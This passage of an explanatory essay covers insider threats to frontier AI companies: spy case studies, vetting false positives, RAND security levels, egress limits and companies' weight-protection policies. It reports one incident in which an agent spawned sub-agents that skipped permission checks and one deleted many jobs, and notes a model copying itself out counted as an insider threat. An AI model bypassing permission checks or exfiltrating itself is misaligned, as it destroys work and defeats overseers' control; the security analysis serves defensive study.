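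The study also covers only known spies. Americans who walk into an embassy under FBI surveillance are easier to catch than those whom a skilled foreign service recruits and trains, so volunteers may make up a smaller share of all spies than the study suggests. Undiscovered spies may also have had different motives. Herbig's team worked mainly from press reports and books, without interviewing the spies, and had to judge which of several motives was the main one.

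Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening, but some of it must come from the way the sample works. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the sample leaves out anyone who began in 2000 and was still undetected in 2015.

*Seven Science-Based Commandments* draws on the same research to argue that vetting at hiring is not enough. It concludes that every spy except Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency seems to have entered government without bad intentions. There were probably more exceptions. By Herbig's own account, Cuba recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student. It also told Kendall Myers, a university lecturer, to look for a job with access to secrets, and he then became a State Department analyst. Still, the great majority of the spies seem to have turned after they were hired, as Martin and Mercer also found for insiders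 in general.

### Warnings that colleagues ignored

Colleagues are in the best position to notice if someone turns against their employer after being hired. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from many kinds of organisation as lessons for managers of nuclear sites. It cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92% acted after a setback at work such as a demotion or dismissal. Those figures come from looking back at known saboteurs, so they don't show how many harmless employees also worried someone or had a setback.

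The US Army ignored warnings about Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. His supervisors gave him good reviews, and he was about to move to another base, where they would no longer have to deal with him. When an FBI-led team came across his emails to a known terrorist, it checked those reviews, found nothing wrong and never interviewed anyone who worked with him.

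An AI company could easily have the same problem. A manager who needs a rare specialist to finish a training run has a strong reason to overlook odd behaviour, and a good reference is an easy way to get rid of a difficult employee. Bunn and Sagan suggest that managers test whether reports get through. They also recommend fair complaint procedures and action against bullying bosses. These measures are inexpensive and may prevent some grievances.

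People who know the checks can also avoid them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided job moves that would have required a polygraph. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed his polygraph tests while spying. But another CIA officer, Harold Nicholson, failed a routine test in October 1995, according to Herbig. That test was useful because investigators then looked into his travel and finances and found other evidence. They arrested him a year later.

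Vetting does not help much when someone threatens a trustworthy person's family. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland took hostage the families of two bank managers, who were both needed to open the vault, and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually attributed the attacks to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so he was never tried.

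Ivins's behaviour and mental health should have alarmed the army, whether or not he sent the letters. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and reported in 2011. He had been obsessed with a sorority for decades and had broken into one of its houses. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, and in emails to a friend he described paranoid and delusional thoughts. The panel concluded that he should not have had a clearance, and that the army could have found the evidence in his medical records before the attacks if it had looked.

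Several things help explain why Ivins kept his access. The army introduced a reliability programme for its biological laboratories only after 2001. Therapists owe their patients confidentiality. Colleagues saw him as productive and friendly, though eccentric. Bunn and Sagan call this the "halo effect", in which managers assume that someone they like is also trustworthy. Ivins helped the FBI analyse the spores from one of the letters, passed a polygraph in 2002, and received a high civilian award from the Defense Department in 2003.

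The panel judged Ivins after the FBI had named him, and its chairman had long worked as a consultant to the bureau. Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. But a plan to poison someone is alarming at any time, and is a much stronger reason to remove a person from an anthrax laboratory than seeing a psychiatrist. A programme that penalises people for getting treatment encourages them to avoid doctors, which leaves managers knowing even less.

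The evidence that Ivins sent the anthrax letters is weaker than the evidence that he was unfit for the job. Investigators used four genetic mutations to trace the spores to a flask in his charge. In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from that flask but did not prove it. The same mutations could have arisen separately in another batch, and the FBI had not fully explored this possibility. More than a hundred other people had access to the flask or to spores from it. The committee did not judge the rest of the case, such as Ivins's unusual late nights alone in the laboratory.

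Investigators had spent years pursuing another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick, Steven Hatfill, before they settled on Ivins. Hatfill was innocent, but the publicity wrecked his career, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million.

### Why most of the people a test flags are innocent

Hatfill was one man, but a company that screens all its staff will wrongly suspect many people. Suppose it has 5,000 employees, of whom five really intend to steal or sabotage something. A test catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

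5 × 0.80 = 4 real thieves or saboteurs

4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 100 innocent people

Only about 4% of the people flagged are guilty, and the test misses one guilty person. These figures are invented, and no existing test predicts betrayal nearly this accurately.

The result gets worse if betrayal is rarer. At the rate of one known spy per 100,000 clearance holders, a company of 5,000 people would have 0.05 spies on average. The test would still flag about 100 innocent people, or roughly 2,500 for every real spy it caught. The true rate at an AI company that foreign intelligence services are targeting could be much higher, but nobody knows.

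Repeating the test each year adds to the problem. If errors in different years are independent, about 18% of innocent employees will come under suspicion at least once in ten years. Errors caused by something lasting, such as having relatives abroad, will instead cast suspicion on the same people repeatedly.

A second check helps. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, both checks will flag about three guilty people and two innocent ones from the original group. But real checks rarely make unrelated mistakes. For example, a person with large debts may fail both a credit check and an interview about money, and the second failure adds almost no new information.

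The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. If someone spends an hour checking file-access records for each flag, a hundred flags take a few weeks' work. If the company suspends everyone who is flagged, it loses the work of a hundred people and gives them all a grievance. The United States pushed Qian Xuesen towards China in much this way. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* accordingly treats the follow-up as more important than the list of warning signs.

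### What an AI company may ask

Private employers cannot copy government vetting in full. The rules in California, where several leading AI companies are based, are broadly as follows.

| Inquiry | Government clearance or reliability programme | Private employer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal convictions | Yes | Yes, after a conditional job offer |
| Credit record | Yes | For some jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
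| Psychological examination | Yes, in the Human Reliability Program | Not before a job offer, and for current staff only if the job justifies it |
| Polygraph | For some posts | Almost never |
| Citizenship | Citizens only, with rare exceptions | May check the right to work, but generally may not prefer citizens |

The company can, however, record what people do on its own computers, which is often more useful than an applicant's history. Google's records, for example, showed that Linwei Ding began copying company files three years after he joined.

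Export rules complicate the question of citizenship, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it. Herbig describes John Reece Roth, a physics professor in Tennessee who received a four-year prison sentence for letting a Chinese and an Iranian student work on drone research for the US Air Force. An AI company doing such work may therefore have to ask about nationality for some projects, even though the law forbids it to discriminate on that basis in the rest of its hiring.

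Limiting all frontier research to citizens would greatly weaken it by excluding many leading researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had taken them in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, but many of these researchers would be ineligible for a clearance.

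Birthplace is also a poor guide to loyalty. Secrecy News reported that 65% of the American spies in the 2008 edition of Herbig's study were native-born. If the foreign-born 35% came from only 10% of clearance holders (another invented figure), foreign-born staff would spy at about five times the rate of native-born staff, but that rate would still be only 3.5 in 100,000. Officials can reasonably worry that an authoritarian government will threaten a researcher's relatives. A researcher under such pressure needs to be able to tell somebody at the company without losing the job, and broad suspicion of foreigners makes the researcher less likely to speak up.

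### Proposals to vet AI staff

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose adapting government vetting for staff who handle model weights, sensitive code and unpublished methods. They say most technology companies check only criminal records and past employment. Companies could either put people in the most sensitive jobs through the full clearance process or borrow parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. Either way, they want companies to repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

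The second option would be easier to extend to non-citizens, but it would need new law, since a company cannot search intelligence files itself. Gekker and colleagues accept that governments would have to decide who must comply and how to protect the information. A narrower 2025 proposal, Section 1627 of the annual defence bill, concerned security requirements, including ones on insider threats, for companies that supply AI to the Defense Department.

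A government check could reveal a connection that an employer would never find. It could also stop applicants who use stolen identities, as North Korean workers have done to get remote jobs at American companies. Careful identity checks should catch many of these workers at little cost and without any judgement of character.

There is much less evidence that deeper checks would reduce theft by people who become disloyal after they join. Martin and Mercer note that many established personnel security practices have only limited research support. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enhanced checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict vetting could slow research, put off talented people and leave a company dependent on the few who pass.

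These problems are much smaller if a company vets few people. With 50 employees under review instead of 5,000, a test that wrongly flags 2% would produce about one false alarm a round, which the company could investigate carefully and fairly. The Department of Energy applies a similar principle in its Human Reliability Program. A manager who wants to add a new kind of job to the program must first check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the screening unnecessary. If they would, the department adopts those controls wherever practical.

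## Limiting what any one employee can do with model weights

Even after careful vetting, a company has to trust its employees, but it can rely less on that trust by ensuring that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights. RAND explains why this is more practical for weights than for a company's other secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, whereas its architecture, the structure that developers choose before training, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Many people also need to know the architecture to do their jobs, but most people who use a model need only its answers and don't have to access the weights.

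### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND introduced a scale that ranks protection for weights by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Roughly what the attacker can spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
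| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the first security level meant to stop insiders, along with criminal gangs. An employee with a grudge may have little money or hacking skill, but already has a badge and a password. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service also has its money and experts, so stopping that person takes SL4 or SL5.

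SL1 and SL2 rely mostly on ordinary good practice, such as giving people only the access their jobs require. Most of the measures against insiders begin at SL3 and become stricter above it. The company keeps all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, because it can't guard a copy it has lost track of. It reduces the number of people who can read the weights, and everyone else works through a restricted interface that lets them question, test or train the model without giving them the weights. Anyone who needs the weights must get a second person's approval. The company also hires testers who start with an employee's access and try to steal the weights, since a test attack from the internet would not show what an insider could do.

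For SL5, RAND adds networks with no outside connection, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. Some of this still needed research in 2024.

The scale is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. The scale also covers only theft, so a company could reach SL5 and still be vulnerable to an employee who corrupts a model's training data.

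RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a leading model were permanently leaked. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks apparently came from people who had permission to use the weights but did not work for the developer. A company that counts only its own staff will therefore underestimate how many people could leak a model.

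### What a limit on outgoing data achieves

A company can cap how fast data leaves the computers that hold its weights, which security staff call an egress limit. The time needed to copy a file out is its size divided by the permitted speed, so files as large as the weights take longer to copy.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes, which makes 2 terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, the copy takes

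2,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

| What leaves | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| Training notes | 2 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |

The limit gives the company more time to notice a theft of weights, but does not stop it. If monitoring has a 2% chance each day of spotting the transfer (an invented figure), it will catch about 5% of thieves who need 2.3 days and about 99% of those who need 231 days. The extra time is useful only if the company has monitoring. Google took about nineteen months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads, long enough to copy the whole model even at the slower speed.

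The limit does almost nothing to stop an employee from taking ideas. Two megabytes can hold about 50,000 lines of code, the size of a custom training system. The text of the two thousand pages that Ding took would come to perhaps 6 megabytes and could be sent out in a minute. A company can lower the limit further, but a limit low enough to stop a page of notes would also stop the company's normal work.

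That work needs little bandwidth if only the model's answers are sent out. Models write in tokens, which are word fragments of about four bytes each. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows 25,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 500 people at 50 tokens a second each. A company with millions of users would need many such channels and would have to watch their combined traffic. Research is harder to accommodate, because a team moving a model to another data centre has a legitimate reason to send 2 terabytes. The company has to grant such exceptions individually, and a second person's approval matters most for these.

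### Anthropic's controls and the people they leave out

Anthropic has published more than its main competitors about how it protects weights. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in its own policy that is separate from RAND's SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added.

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Requiring a second person also protects against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval. Company laptops run only approved software, and Anthropic plants decoys to catch intruders. It called its limits on outbound data preliminary and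 hoped eventually to make them low enough that copying weights unnoticed would be very difficult. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

Anthropic promised protection against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, a distinction based on access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it. A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. A skilled hacker in the sales department who cannot get access would therefore count as basic.

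Anthropic added the exclusion to its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced it had met the standard. The exclusion covers everyone who would use the two-party control. Anthropic can reasonably restrict these people without guaranteeing the restrictions will hold, but they are the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, including hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials. The company conceded that stopping sophisticated insiders or the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

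The February report also says that Anthropic's coding agents usually ask an employee before running an unfamiliar command. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so employees have become less careful, and even a crudely disguised bad command could get past them. Someone who approves requests for weights could become less careful for the same reason.

### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

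Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and all three also develop their own models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement probably breached Anthropic's policy.

Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's promise that ASL-3 would protect weights against corporate espionage teams. A senior executive at a cloud provider could send such a team into the provider's own data centre. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running machine. He considered this unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He was mainly concerned with whether Anthropic's written commitments meant anything.

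Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company required the same protections in every cloud environment, but he would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that the policy did not cover this scenario because it counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which also includes them.

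Habryka said everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights, and thought most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic.

The disagreement then narrowed to a phrase in the policy, which excludes people with access to "systems that process model weights". A data-centre technician may be able to touch such a machine without having permission to read the weights on it. Karnofsky said he had understood the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and was not sure why the wording was different. On his reading, Anthropic's promise would cover the technician, and keeping it would depend on how well the cloud provider's machines resist attacks by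 their own operators.

Another participant described Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that even its most privileged staff cannot reach customers' data. An outside security firm had examined Nitro and found no gaps that undermined this claim. Habryka answered that people with physical access to machines have a long history of defeating the machines' protections. He added that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what secure hardware would require, which suggested to him that ordinary data centres did not yet meet that standard.

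Habryka's argument about the policy's wording is stronger than his argument about the danger. He bases his view that a team could extract the weights on his own reading and on conversations with people in the field, not on a demonstration. But if Karnofsky is right about who counts as an insider, Anthropic promised less than most readers would have understood. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy, but Anthropic's risk report three months later still defined sophisticated insiders by access to "systems that process model weights".

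A third participant raised a problem that does not depend on cloud providers. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the exclusion covers many of Anthropic's technical staff, a company that cannot stop those employees may also struggle to stop a criminal using one of their accounts. Two-party approval is meant to prevent this, but outsiders cannot check how well it works.

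### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, left the exclusion in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger at rud.is, relays the company's statement that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Anthropic is admitting this about itself but making an informed judgement about its rivals, since it cannot see all their defences.

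Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies, and better models give attackers better tools. Stricter customer checks and safeguards against training rival models on its models' answers also give people who want a model without restrictions more reason to steal the weights.

The report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not say which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, though it also prevents readers from knowing how far to rely on the controls.

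One incident in the report shows how an employee can escape monitoring without trying to. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many other jobs, and Anthropic learned of the incident from the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on such systems.

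Another incident involved people who could use a model but had no access to its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key worked for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes. Securing the weights would not have prevented this, because the contractors only needed to query the model.

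In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) praises Anthropic for disclosing so many embarrassing failures but objects that it still protects its weights only to the ASL-3 standard. The report revealed that Anthropic was using an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model available outside the company. Zvi thinks the theft of that model would be extremely bad. A state that stole it would have a more capable model than Anthropic's customers do.

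### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post on its research infrastructure. Access to stored research weights required approval from more than one person, and computers in the research environment could send data only to approved internet addresses. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security further after DeepSeek's rise, adding fingerprint checks at some doors and restricting discussion of certain projects to staff admitted to them. This compartmentation protects ideas that could leak despite limits on outbound data.

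The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are recommendations for developers of such models and don't indicate what level Google has reached.

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* says that if a model poses a high risk, Meta will limit access to a core research team. If the risk is critical, Meta will stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. Such limits cannot protect the Llama models whose weights Meta has already published. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI promises enough security to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Eight days later,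 xAI sued Xuechen Li. If its allegations are true, its controls had not stopped Li, an engineer, from copying all of its source code.

These documents are a poor basis for ranking the companies' security. They describe what the companies intend to do and the controls they chose to disclose. Anthropic's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because it has published more about its failures.

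### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed official measures. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that covers insider threats. For unreleased weights, they keep a register of the devices and places that store them, limit and regularly review who has access, and harden the interfaces through which staff use the model. They also run background checks on people who could reach the weights and have outside experts review their security. The Code also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat.

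The Code does not distinguish basic insiders from sophisticated ones. Anthropic has signed it, so European regulators may have to decide whether protection against basic insiders is enough. OpenAI and Google have also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models either way. The European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026.

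Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company, though they may redact details for security reasons. The law does not set a minimum number of approvers or a maximum number of people with access, so a company with weak controls can comply by describing them accurately. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, but that requirement covers the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

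Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report how many staff have each kind of access, which would fill part of this gap. The reports would go to regulators confidentially, since a public count would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets. Regulators could compare one report with the next and ask why a number had risen. Companies would also have to count these staff, something the NSA could not do for its own privileged users before Snowden's leaks.

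The United States is adding voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover weights, auditors, unlike readers of a published framework, could check the list of people with access against the system's own settings, look for copies missing from the register, and submit a fake request to see whether anyone approves it.

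### The cost to research

The time spent on approvals depends on how many people need them. As an invented example, suppose 200 researchers each request access to weights twice a week, and each request takes half an hour of waiting and ten minutes of an approver's time. That adds up to about 267 hours a week, equivalent to 3.3% of the researchers' working time. If a restricted interface lets 180 of them work without access to the weights, the total falls to about 27 hours. A good interface can therefore improve both security and speed, but somebody has to build it, and it must support experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

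Alignment researchers may find limits on access to model weights harder to work under than most employees do. Some study what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, which can require much deeper access than asking it questions. A company can run their analysis on the secured machines and let only the results out, but those results can be large. If the rules slow this work too much, the company may protect its model from theft but learn less about whether the model is safe.

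Complete isolation would reduce productivity more. In early 2026 Anthropic planned to measure the loss by building a small mock-up of a research environment with isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company postponed the first phase to September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. By then it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and was using them to measure the loss, though it had done little on physical security. It gave no figure for the loss. It also planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

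Some people doubt that better security is worth having. In the discussion of Habryka's post, one participant argued that weak security could slow the AI race, because a company will hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that its competitors can steal. Rivals could also examine stolen weights for dangers that the developer had hidden. The participant called this a terrible substitute for proper audits, but doubted that anything better would arrive soon. However, a thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and safety limits, and the next thief might be a criminal group with no interest in checking the model for dangers.

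Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stricter controls than the company has now. It says that once AI can automate research, every frontier developer should have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Even a malicious insider with the highest level of access should not be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unconditionally, because a developer that slows down alone may let less careful competitors take the lead.

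Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage by staff and by other AI systems. It also sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a broad hardening of the company's systems, by which time Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the items on its list. Anthropic recommends controls on everyone once models can automate the work of large research teams. It considers it plausible that its own models could do this as soon as early 2027, months before the hardening is due.
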